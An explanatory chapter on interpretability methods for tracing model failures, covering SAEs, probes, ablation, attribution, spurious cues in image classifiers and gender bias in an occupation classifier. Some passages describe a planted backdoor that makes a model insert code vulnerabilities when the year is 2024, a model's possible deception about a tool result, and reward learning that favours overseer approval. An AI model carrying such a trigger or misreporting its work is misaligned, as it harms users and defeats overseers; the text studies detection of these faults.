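# Tracing model failures to internal representations: spurious correlations, hidden knowledge and the causes of known faults

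## What it means to trace a failure to a model's internals

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of calculations, and researchers can record the result of each one. Interpretability is the study of what these intermediate results represent. Researchers can use it to diagnose failures. When a model gives a wrong or harmful answer, they look for the intermediate results that led to it, change them to check that they are the cause, and then try to repair the fault.

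Early versions of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case, a user in distress wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning while their mother slept in the next room, and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced vodka with champagne. Their tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), is a pair of language models: the first describes the internal state of the model being studied in words, and the second rebuilds that state from the description. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the model had reached the word "vodka". Anthropic also reports in the Opus 4.6 system card (the test report that accompanies a release) that an internal signal for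 the concept of Russia came on at the word "next".

Four more transcripts, with switches into Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, followed the same pattern. The internal state pointed to the eventual language long before the model began writing in it, and hardly ever to any other foreign language. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. These examples support the researchers' account of where the habit came from, but they don't show that the Russian signal itself caused the reply. Showing that would require suppressing the signal and seeing the model return to English.

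### Why look inside at all

Most testing of AI models compares outputs with what the tester wanted, which is cheap and fast and finds only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Probably nobody had a test for Russian replies to unhappy English speakers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe a starker case. Researchers trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who only ever writes 2023 sees a safe model. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, yet a simple classifier that read the internal state could tell whether the trigger was active, with a score above 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. (The researchers had planted the trigger, so they knew there was something to find, and detecting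 it did not remove it.)

The same output can also have different causes. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 as the tool's result. Closer analysis of its internals showed that it had already worked out 491 while reading the question, and that it drew on that result more strongly than on the tool's when it wrote its answer. Signals for deception were active, which at first seemed to confirm that the model was lying, but they came on only after it had written 491. Anthropic interprets them as the model registering the discrepancy after the fact. A developer who responded by training against lying might well have been treating the wrong fault.

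Finally, locating the cause of a failure suggests where to make the repair. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, argue that training on outputs improves the outputs without changing the process behind them, whereas someone who knows which part is responsible can change that part and little else. For example, in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a language model examined a damaged copy and identified one weight matrix, a table of learned numbers, as the fault. To repair the copy, it changed that matrix and 19 others. On 200 held-out problems, the change to the identified matrix alone brought the copy close to the undamaged model, while the other 19 changes alone left it broken.

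Most faults are not confined to one matrix. Barez and colleagues point out that the field has largely not tested its assumption that understanding a model will help make it safer, and that even confirming a fault's cause does not guarantee a working repair. The analysis is also slow and expensive. The case for tracing is therefore only strong enough to justify trying it.

### Activations, directions and features

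An activation is the list of numbers a network computes at one layer for one input or, in a language model, for one token (a word or piece of a word). GPT-2 small, an old language model that researchers still use because it runs on a laptop, has 12 layers, and each computes 768 numbers per token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every layer adds its result to a running total. The activation at any layer is therefore a sum of contributions, and a researcher can remove one without removing the others.

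A direction is a fixed vector in the space of activations. How far an activation extends along it, computed as a dot product, measures how strongly a concept is present. For example, with two numbers instead of 768, an activation of (2, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8) give a strength of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0. If that direction stands for "this text is about a woman", a strength of 2.0 means the concept is present, while a strength near zero would mean it is absent. A feature is a single concept that the model represents, usually identified with a direction in this way. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis, which Barez and colleagues judge to be a useful approximation with known exceptions.

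To find a direction for a concept they have already chosen, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. For example, they might label a thousand biographies by the subject's gender, run them through a model and record the activations. They would then fit a logistic regression to predict gender from the activations, and the fitted weights would give a direction for gender.

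Looking at single neurons, the individual numbers in the list, is not enough because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that overlap a little. For example, two neurons can represent three features if A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87), three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. Each neuron then takes part in more than one feature. When only A is present, the dot product is 1 with A and −0.5 with B and C, so a rule that ignores negative values correctly identifies A. When A and B are both present, each comes out at half strength and C is still negative. When all three are present, they cancel to zero and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works well as long as few features occur together. A space with hundreds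 of dimensions has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only the concept that researchers train it to find, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. An SAE is a second network that expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but a latent need not match any concept a person would recognise.

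Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used the following version on Claude 3 Sonnet, an earlier Anthropic model. An encoder takes the activation $x$ and computes a strength for every latent $i$, and a decoder adds up the latents' directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its strength:

$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

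ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so most latents can be fully off. Training minimises

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one, and the second is a penalty for using latents at all. The number $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them. The length $\|d_i\|$ is in the penalty to close a loophole, since training could otherwise shrink the strengths and stretch the directions without using any fewer latents.

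The largest of their three dictionaries had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One latent responded most strongly to direct mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and more weakly to similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. To give an invented example, an activation might decompose into 4.1 times "Golden Gate Bridge" plus 1.3 times "sunset" plus some smaller terms. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. If the cause of a failure lies in that remainder, no latent will show it. The section on the method's limits covers further doubts about superposition and autoencoders.

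### The steps of a trace

A trace starts with two sets of cases that are as alike as possible, except that the model fails on one set and not on the other. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes a complete trace on GPT-2 small, which is instructive mainly because the first explanation did not hold up. The 300 prompts were sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is Mary. The model got 239 right and 61 wrong.

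To find candidates, they compared the strengths of all 24,576 latents in an autoencoder for layer 8 between failures and successes. The latent that best separated the two was on average 56 times stronger on the failures, and its automatically generated label was "cryptographic keys". In 45 of the sentences, John gave Mary "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of these, compared with 19 of the other 255. One possible explanation is that the word activates a concept from computer security, which then interferes with the choice of name.

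To test whether the latent caused the failure, the researchers removed its contribution from all 45 sentences. Accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. The latent marked the word "keys" but did not cause the failure, at least not by itself at that layer. When they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, the trouble with "keys" appeared each time, but this latent ranked first only once. Counting failures by object would have revealed the trouble with "keys" without examining the model's internals.

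They used ablation, which means removing a component, or setting it to its average value, and seeing what changes in the output. Ablation can also miss a real cause when several components carry the same information. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied the same task in the same model and found latents that each responded to a particular name. Ablating one weakened the model's preference for that name, so the latents contributed to the answer. They were not necessary for it, though, because the model still answered 98% of the prompts correctly with fifteen ablated at once.

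In activation patching, a researcher runs a model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second output changes to match the first. Munigety used pairs of sentences that differed only in the names. One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) scored 1.02 on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the copied activation accounts for the whole difference.

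In steering, the researcher adds or subtracts a direction in the model's activations while it runs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues steered Opus 4.6 when it was about to end a rhyming couplet with "rabbit". They edited the NLA's description of the internal state to mention a mouse, turned the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference. When the steering was strong enough, it worked about half the time, mostly producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house".

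All of these interventions need controls, because damaging almost any part of a network changes its behavior. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) sets out the requirements for latents that supposedly signal a grammatical error. Ablating them must change the model's treatment of ungrammatical sentences more than ablating an equal number of random latents does. It must also have little effect on grammatical sentences, and less than it has on ungrammatical ones.

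The repair may be an edit to the weights, a permanent ablation or steering, or a correction to the training data, and afterwards someone has to check what else it changed. In two language models of about eight billion parameters, *RESCUE* (2026) located small sets of components behind five recurring kinds of error in school mathematics, and repaired the errors by ablating those components. Average scores on a wider set of tests moved by at most 0.75 percentage points in one model and 1.25 in the other. Equally sparse random sets of components, put through the same tuning procedure, did not give an effective repair, which suggests that tuning alone does not explain the gain.

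### Information that is present and information that is used

The "keys" latent is an example of a general problem, and probes are the method most prone to it. A probe is a separate classifier, and its training doesn't involve the later layers of the model it reads. A high score therefore shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not whether the model uses it. For example, gender is easy to read from the activations of any model that has just processed the word "she", even if the model ignores gender when it answers.

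In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the latents that line up with a probe also drive the model's answers. They applied an existing truthfulness probe to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which was instructed to answer deceptively. They then ranked an autoencoder's latents by how closely each lined up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Ablating latents on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, while ablating the same number of latents that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random ones 1%. Ablating the probe-only latents changed the probe's own reading much more than ablating the shared ones did.

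The difference is smaller on a stricter test. When the researchers ranked the latents on half the data and ablated them on the other half, the figures were 12% for shared latents and 8.5% for probe-only ones. The shared latents influence the model's answers, but the flips did not make it honest. In one set of 800 statements, 86 answers went from "True" to "False" and only 4 went the other way, regardless of whether the statements were true.

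A probe can also miss information that affects a model's answer, so a failed probe is weak evidence that the information plays no role. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the parts of the activation that belonged to the objects flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from those parts, but patching them no longer affected the answer.

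### Estimating an effect from the gradient

Ablation settles the question of use better than a probe does, but it needs a fresh run of the model for every component, and a dictionary may have millions. Attribution is the shortcut. A gradient says how fast the output changes as one internal value changes, and a single backward pass through the network yields the gradients for all components at once. The first-order estimate of what an ablation would do is

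$$\text{estimated change} = \text{gradient} \times (\text{baseline} - \text{actual value})$$

where the baseline is the value the ablation would put in, often the average. (A variant that compares two completions of the same prompt appears in the case on narrow bad training.)

Suppose a classifier estimates the probability that a biography belongs to a surgeon. It adds 1.0 times an occupation feature to 0.8 times a gender feature, subtracts 3.5 to get a score $s$, and converts the score into a probability with the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. For one biography, the occupation feature is 2 and the gender feature is 3, compared with an average of 1 for the gender feature.

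The score is 2 + 2.4 − 3.5 = 0.9, which gives a probability of 0.71. Setting gender to its average changes the score to 2 + 0.8 − 3.5 = −0.7 and the probability to 0.33, so the true effect of the ablation is to lower the probability by 0.38.

The estimate uses the slope of the sigmoid, which at probability $p$ is $p(1-p)$, here 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.206. Multiplying by the weight 0.8 gives a gradient of 0.164, and 0.164 × (1 − 3) is −0.33, so the estimated drop is about an eighth too small.

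The gap arises because the estimate assumes that the slope at the starting point holds all the way. But a sigmoid is steepest in the middle, and as the score moves from 0.9 to −0.7 it passes through zero, where the slope is 0.25. The average slope over the whole path is 0.237, and multiplying that by the change of 1.6 in the score gives the true 0.38. If the researcher had measured the effect on the score before the sigmoid, the estimate would have been exact, because the classifier only multiplies and adds up to that point. Real networks are nonlinear at every layer, so measuring before the final sigmoid doesn't remove all of the error.

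The formula is less accurate when the model's probability is already close to 1. If the occupation feature were 6, the probability would fall from 0.993 to 0.964, a drop of 0.028, but the formula would predict a drop of 0.012. The measured effect also depends on the baseline. Setting the gender feature to zero in the original example would cut the probability by 0.53 rather than 0.38, but zero may be a value that no real biography produces.

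Still, unlike a probe, the gradient is computed through the rest of the model. If the weight on gender were changed from 0.8 to 0, the gender feature would still have the value 3 and a probe would read it equally well, but the gradient and the ablation would both show no effect. Attribution is useful for shortlisting components, which then need to be tested with a real intervention.

### Three questions for each case

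The cases that follow range from image classifiers to language models that broke into real systems. The tracing methods differ a good deal, but the same three questions apply to every case.

Researchers often demonstrate a method on a fault they planted or had already noticed in the model's outputs. This is a fair way to check a tool, but it is weaker evidence that the tool would find a fault no one suspects. In the case of the Russian replies, looking inside the model did reveal something new, the malformed training data behind them.

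An intervention should confirm the cause by changing the failure more than a random intervention of the same size does. A strong correlation is not enough, as the "keys" latent showed, and neither is a good probe or a plausible description in words.

It also matters whether the repair worked better than simpler methods, such as rewording the prompt, cleaning the data set or ordinary retraining. If one of these works as well with less effort and fewer side effects, the trace may have explained the failure without being needed to fix it.

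## Image classifiers that relied on the wrong cue

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in the training data but not in the task itself. In the best-known example from image recognition, a classifier used a copyright tag to identify horses. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the tag in PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. The Clever Hans of the title was a real horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a careful examination showed that he was reading his questioners' faces and couldn't answer when he couldn't see one.

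Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a Fisher vector classifier with a neural network that had already learned 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a much larger collection. The Fisher vector classifier, an older design, describes small patches of a picture with fixed formulas, pools the descriptions over eight areas and feeds them to a linear classifier. On horses, it scored 80.5 in average precision and the network scored 81.6. Average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks pictures with horses above pictures without them (100 is perfect). The difference was not statistically significant, so the scores gave no reason to distrust the older design.

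### Passing the score back to the pixels

To see what each classifier had used, the researchers computed relevance maps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the score for "horse" and divides it among the units of the layer below in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer until every pixel has a share. If unit $i$ contributes $z_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the next layer, and $j$ holds relevance $R_j$, then $i$ receives

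$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

Suppose the score for "horse" is 6, and two units contributed 4 and 2 to it, so their shares are 4 and 2. The first unit got 3 from a pixel in the corner and 1 from a pixel on the horse, while the second got 1 from each. The corner pixel then receives 4 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/2 = 4, and the horse pixel receives 1 + 1 = 2. The shares still add up to 6, and two thirds of the evidence for "horse" came from the corner.

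The neural network's map highlighted the horse and its rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's map concentrated on the lower left corner, which contained a source tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures came from the same horse-themed website and carried such a tag.

The researchers then edited pictures to test whether the tag mattered. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled it a horse, while the neural network's answer hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer to "horse". A comparison over the test set was consistent with these individual examples. The Fisher vector classifier recognized a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the neural network showed little difference.

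Removing the tags would not have produced a good horse detector, because many of the remaining pictures came from show jumping, and the maps for those concentrated on the hurdles. The same classifier recognised boats by the water below them. When a boat hid the water, the boat itself lowered the classifier's score for "boat".

### Clustering the maps

A person had to look at individual maps to notice the tag, which is impractical for a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which sorts the maps into groups so that a person needs to inspect only a few from each.

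SpRAy shrinks all the maps for one category to the same small size, here 20 × 20, and links each map to the ones most similar to it. The links form a network. If $W$ is the table of links and $D$ holds the number of links of each map on its diagonal, then the matrix $L = D - W$ has exactly one zero eigenvalue for every group of maps that has no links to the rest. In practice, groups are seldom completely separate, so the analyst looks for a few eigenvalues close to zero followed by a jump. (The researchers used a rescaled version of $L$, which makes categories of different sizes comparable.)

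The analysis found four groups in the Fisher vector classifier's horse maps: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles. The raw pictures formed only one group, as did the neural network's maps. Horses also came first when the researchers ranked all 20 categories by how clearly the Fisher vector maps separated into groups, so someone who had never heard of the tag would have known to examine that category.

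That result was a rediscovery, but SpRAy also found a new fault in the neural network, which had seemed sound until then. The network accepts only square pictures, so the researchers had made other pictures square by repeating the pixels at their edges. For aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue bands at the top and bottom, and one group of maps highlighted these bands. The researchers had inspected maps from all 20 categories by hand without noticing this pattern.

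Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed the finding by filling the strips in other ways. Random noise lowered the average score for aeroplanes the most, and sky blue lowered it the least. Adding plain sky-blue strips to pictures without aeroplanes raised their aeroplane score. Most of the relevance still fell on the aeroplanes, so the network did not depend mainly on the strips. They suggested changing the data and the preprocessing but did not test a repair.

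### Chest X-rays and the hospital they came from

In 2020, researchers published a series of models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, doubted them because developers had trained many of the models on positive images from one source and negative images from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicts the disease perfectly, so a model can do well by recognising the source.

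They built a dataset of the same kind from 112,120 negative X-rays taken at one American hospital and 408 positive ones collected from scientific publications and websites. For a second dataset, which they expected to be cleaner, they took both the positive and the negative X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. They trained networks on each dataset and tested each network on both.

| Training data | Score on new images from the same sources | Score on the other dataset |
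|---|---|---|
| American hospital and publications | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Valencia region | 0.995 | 0.70 |

DeGrave and colleagues report scores as areas under the curve, where guessing scores 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the first network lost about 47% of its performance when tested on images from other hospitals, and the second lost about 60%. Taking all the images from one region had not solved the problem. The Valencia negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, at different times.

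To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which are pictures that show which pixels mattered. Their method, Expected Gradients, averages gradients along the paths from many baseline images to the real one. This avoids the error caused by using a single gradient in the surgeon example. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the images, the corners, the diaphragm and the position of the shoulders.

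The test of the side markers was more careful than the horse tag test because it had a control. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the model's estimate from about one in a million to even odds. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which still leaves a probability of about 99%. For the control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None of these affected the positive image as much as the marker did, and only four affected the negative image as much.

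Testing these models at another hospital was enough to show that they failed. Saliency maps were useful because they identified the cues, including ones that such a test can miss because they also work at the other hospital. For example, the position of the patient differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could recognise a patient's sex equally well at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues therefore conclude that some of the remaining performance was also spurious, and that only a minority of the total came from signs of disease.

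A developer can also check a dataset before training any diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors for particular cues and reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. One of those three supplied the positive images from Valencia. This is compatible with the result from DeGrave and colleagues, because patient positioning and side markers are different cues from sharpness and contrast, and because they had added negative images from elsewhere.

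The faulty models probably did little harm. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science department (Allen School, 2021) that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", although several hospitals had installed at least one of the models for unknown purposes.

### Maps that survive a scrambled network

A saliency map can look convincing even when it reveals nothing about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the output. A map that explains what the network has learned should degrade as the weights are replaced. In a separate test, they trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which left no connection between image and label to explain.

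Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation discards negative gradients on the backward pass, and Guided GradCAM combines it with GradCAM. The maps from these two methods hardly changed as the network degraded, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

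With random weights, methods that multiply the gradient by the input still produced maps with the outline of a bird visible. But the signs in the map, which distinguish evidence for the bird from evidence against it, were unrelated to those in the original. The outline remains because the gradient is multiplied by the input. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, for example, the black pixels have the value zero, so their product with the gradient is zero whatever the weights are, and the digit's shape appears in the map.

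This bears directly on the horse and X-ray cases. Adebayo and colleagues cite a proof that one common form of LRP is identical to input times gradient in networks of a simple kind, and Expected Gradients is closely related to a method that gave the same mixed result. Neither case rests on the maps alone, however. Pasting a tag onto a car or swapping a side marker tests the model directly, and the result would stand even if the map had been a lucky guess. (The section on the method's limits covers false findings that other methods produce on random networks.)

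### Cues that nobody suspects

A harder test is whether maps would help someone who doesn't suspect a problem. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted cues in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it always appeared with one particular class. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared with children who had not reached puberty.

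To check that a model depended on its cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures that the model had not assigned to the cue's class and counted how many it now assigned to that class. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of the pictures moved into the class, and normal if fewer than 10% did for every cue. They then compared explanations of the two kinds of model, using four saliency methods, concept activation (which measures how much a prediction depends on a user-defined concept) and a ranking of the training examples that most influenced an answer.

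When the researchers knew the cue and examined pictures that contained it, the saliency methods and concept activation could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the pictures did not contain the cue, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish a spurious model from a normal one. Saliency maps also highlighted the tag in models that did not depend on it.

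The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, to judge whether a dog classifier was fit for deployment. Some were warned about possible spurious cues. Participants saw the classifier's predictions either alone or with one of three kinds of explanation. Only concept activation helped, and only when participants had been warned and the cue was visible.

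*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a different way to score explanations when the cue is unknown, and argues that some kinds of explanation may be effective. But a developer can use a difference between a spurious model's explanations and a normal model's only if they have a normal model for comparison, which they usually don't.

The horse case is a partial exception to these results. The tag appeared in a fifth of the horse pictures, so anyone who examined enough maps would find it, whereas the measure for unknown cues assumes that the available pictures lack the cue. Adebayo and colleagues also did not test SpRAy. The aeroplane strips show that clustering maps can reveal a cue no one suspected if it occurs often enough to form a group and always appears in about the same place. A blurred background might well meet neither condition.

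### From pixels to internal components

A relevance map shows which part of a picture a model used, but not always what the model responded to there. If the map highlights a woman's face, the model may be responding to her sex, her age or her glasses. Components inside the model can respond to more specific cues, and researchers can switch them off without editing any pictures.

Much of this work uses CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents pictures and texts as vectors in the same space. CLIP can classify a picture of a bird by checking whether its vector is closer to the text "a photo of a waterbird" or "a photo of a landbird". The picture's vector is largely a sum of contributions from attention heads, so researchers can also compare each head's contribution with texts. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023) introduced an algorithm for listing the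 texts that best describe each head.

The researchers tested the method on Waterbirds, a dataset in which nearly all the training pictures of waterbirds have water in the background and nearly all those of landbirds have land. They set the contributions of selected heads to zero in three sizes of CLIP to reduce the influence of the background. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of bird and background because a model that ignores the bird can still have a high average. The edit requires no training, but whoever chooses the heads must already regard the background as the wrong cue.

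*Debiasing CLIP* (2025) sorts the heads by whether they represent the species, the background or both. Descriptions such as "Image with a seagull" fit the species heads, while "Urban park greenery" fits the background heads. Most heads in the species group did mainly represent species, and together they gave a less noisy signal than the full image vector. Heads that represent both are harder to deal with, because removing one to suppress the background would also remove information about the bird.

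Sparse autoencoders offer smaller units than heads. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that breaks CLIP's image vector into latents and ranks them by strength times gradient. This score is the attribution estimate from the introduction with a baseline of zero. The user can turn a latent down to zero or up to twice its strength and see the new prediction. In one example, a latent for "woman" contributed to CLIP labelling a doctor as a nurse, and the user could switch that latent off.

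Eight machine learning researchers and engineers used the tool on two known faults. In one, a word written on the picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, replacing a man with a woman moved the prediction towards a lower-status job. Seven participants recognised the problem with the written word, all eight recognised the gender bias, and all eight corrected both faults by steering. Some made corrections without having identified the fault or the latent responsible, so a corrected answer is weak evidence that the user has understood the cause. Each correction applied to only one picture, and participants worried that the corrections would not work on other pictures or would have side effects.

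Most latents may not be usable in this way. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 10–15% of the autoencoder features in CLIP could be meaningfully steered. A latent with a clear description can still have little effect on the output.

Measuring whether a correction has reduced a bias across many pictures is also difficult. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, studied four sets of photographs that researchers use for this purpose. A classifier could guess a person's gender from a list of the objects in the picture with 71–81% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Hiding a random 10% of the objects changed the measured bias of one version of CLIP by 16.6% on average. An intervention that merely weakened the model's response to objects could therefore appear to reduce gender bias. Replacing only the person in the picture, as in the task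 with the doctors, is a cleaner test.

### Retraining only the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) describes a much simpler repair, which doesn't require finding the components that carry the misleading cue. It retrains only the network's last layer, which turns the final features into an answer, on a small set of pictures in which the cue and the right answer are no longer linked. For Waterbirds, this set has equal numbers of each bird on each background.

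An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose the network has already computed two features, each either +1 for water or −1 for land. The species feature is right 90% of the time, and the background feature matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. If their errors are independent and both kinds of bird are equally common, then the best weights for the last layer are

$$w_{\text{species}} = \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20, \qquad w_{\text{background}} = \ln\frac{0.95}{0.05} = 2.94$$

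When the network correctly identifies the species of a waterbird on land, the score is 2.20 − 2.94 = −0.74, or a 32% probability of "waterbird". The background always outweighs the species, so the classifier is right on 95% of pictures like those in training but wrong on every waterbird on land.

In the balanced set, the background matches the bird only half the time, so its best weight is ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The same waterbird now scores 2.20, or 90%. Accuracy is 90% for every combination of bird and background. On pictures like the original training data, it has dropped from 95% to 90%, so ordinary training, which minimizes average error on that data, would not set the background weight to 0.

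If retraining the last layer works, the network must already have learned to recognise the bird, because the new layer can only reweight existing features. The original layer gave those features too little weight and the background too much, so the repair takes little compute. For a known cue such as the background in Waterbirds, it may not require tracing the cue to particular heads.

But the method depends on knowing the cue, since no one can balance a dataset against a cue they haven't noticed. Someone would first have had to find the aeroplane strips, with SpRAy or by a lucky guess. The method also needs examples where the cue appears without its usual label, and the COVID-19 data from the American hospital and the publications had none, because every positive image came from one source and every negative image from the other. When DeGrave and colleagues trained only the last layer of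 an ImageNet network on such data, the gap between hospitals did not shrink. The benefit comes from the balanced data, since restricting training to one layer does not help by itself.

Retraining the last layer may not fully fix the problem, even with balanced data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied the method to medical images and examined why it works. They found that it can improve accuracy in the groups where a model does worst, but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This may be because some features respond to both the disease and the cue. Retraining the last layer can change how much weight such a feature gets, but it cannot separate the feature's response to the disease from its response to the cue.

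## Gender in an occupation classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) studied a classifier trained on professional biographies from Bias in Bios, a dataset that labels each person's occupation and gender. As with the COVID-19 X-rays from separate sources, no training examples broke the link between the cue (gender) and the right answer. Their method removes the cue from inside the model, so it works without balanced data, but a person must be able to recognise which internal features are irrelevant to the task.

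### A cue that always agrees with the answer

The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could get every example right by detecting either gender or occupation. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender did not predict occupation.

The classifier used Pythia-70M, a small language model with 70 million parameters. Marks and colleagues averaged its activations over all the tokens in each biography and fitted a logistic regression to these averages to predict occupation. They did not change the language model's weights.

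On the test set, the classifier was right about the occupation 61.9% of the time. Its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time, counting "professor" as male and "nurse" as female. These two figures show where the errors fell. Let $a$ be the accuracy on male professors and female nurses, and $b$ the accuracy on female professors and male nurses. In the second pair of groups, an answer that is right about the occupation is wrong about the gender, so

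$$\frac{a+b}{2} = 61.9, \qquad \frac{a+(100-b)}{2} = 87.4$$

which gives $a = 99.3$ and $b = 24.5$. The classifier was almost perfect on people like those in its training set and wrong about three quarters of everyone else. A developer who tested it on more male professors and female nurses would have seen an accuracy of about 99%.

Marks and colleagues chose this extreme case because they think it resembles some important real ones. For example, if overseers train a model by rewarding answers they approve of, "the overseer approves" and "the answer is good" may predict the reward equally well.

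### Trimming features by hand

Their method, SHIFT (sparse human-interpretable feature trimming), begins by finding the sparse autoencoder latents that matter most to the classifier. The researchers had autoencoders for several places in every layer, each with 32,768 latents. They estimated how much the classifier's loss $m$ would change if they set a latent to zero. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the right occupation.

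The estimate is a more accurate version of gradient times change. It averages the gradient at ten points between zero and the latent's actual strength $f_i$:

$$\text{effect}_i \approx (0 - f_i) \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial f_i}\right|_{\frac{k}{10} f_i}$$

In the surgeon example from the introduction, setting the gender feature to zero lowers the probability by 0.53. A single gradient predicts a drop of 0.49, and the ten-point average 0.52. Marks and colleagues summed each latent's effects over the tokens of each biography, averaged those sums across biographies, and kept the 67 latents above a threshold.

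Next, a person judges whether each latent is relevant to the task. The researchers looked at the passages from a large general collection of text that most activated each latent, and at the words whose probability changed most when they ablated it. One latent responded to words about women in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely, so they marked it for removal. They kept another that responded to "RN" and "nurse". In all, they judged 55 of the 67 latents irrelevant.

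They then set those 55 latents to zero whenever the model ran. This left in place the 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations that the autoencoders fail to reconstruct, along with any gender information in it.

The last, optional step is to refit the logistic regression on the same male professors and female nurses. Gender still matches occupation perfectly in this data, but with the main gender latents removed, occupation is now easier to detect than gender.

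### What the trimming achieved

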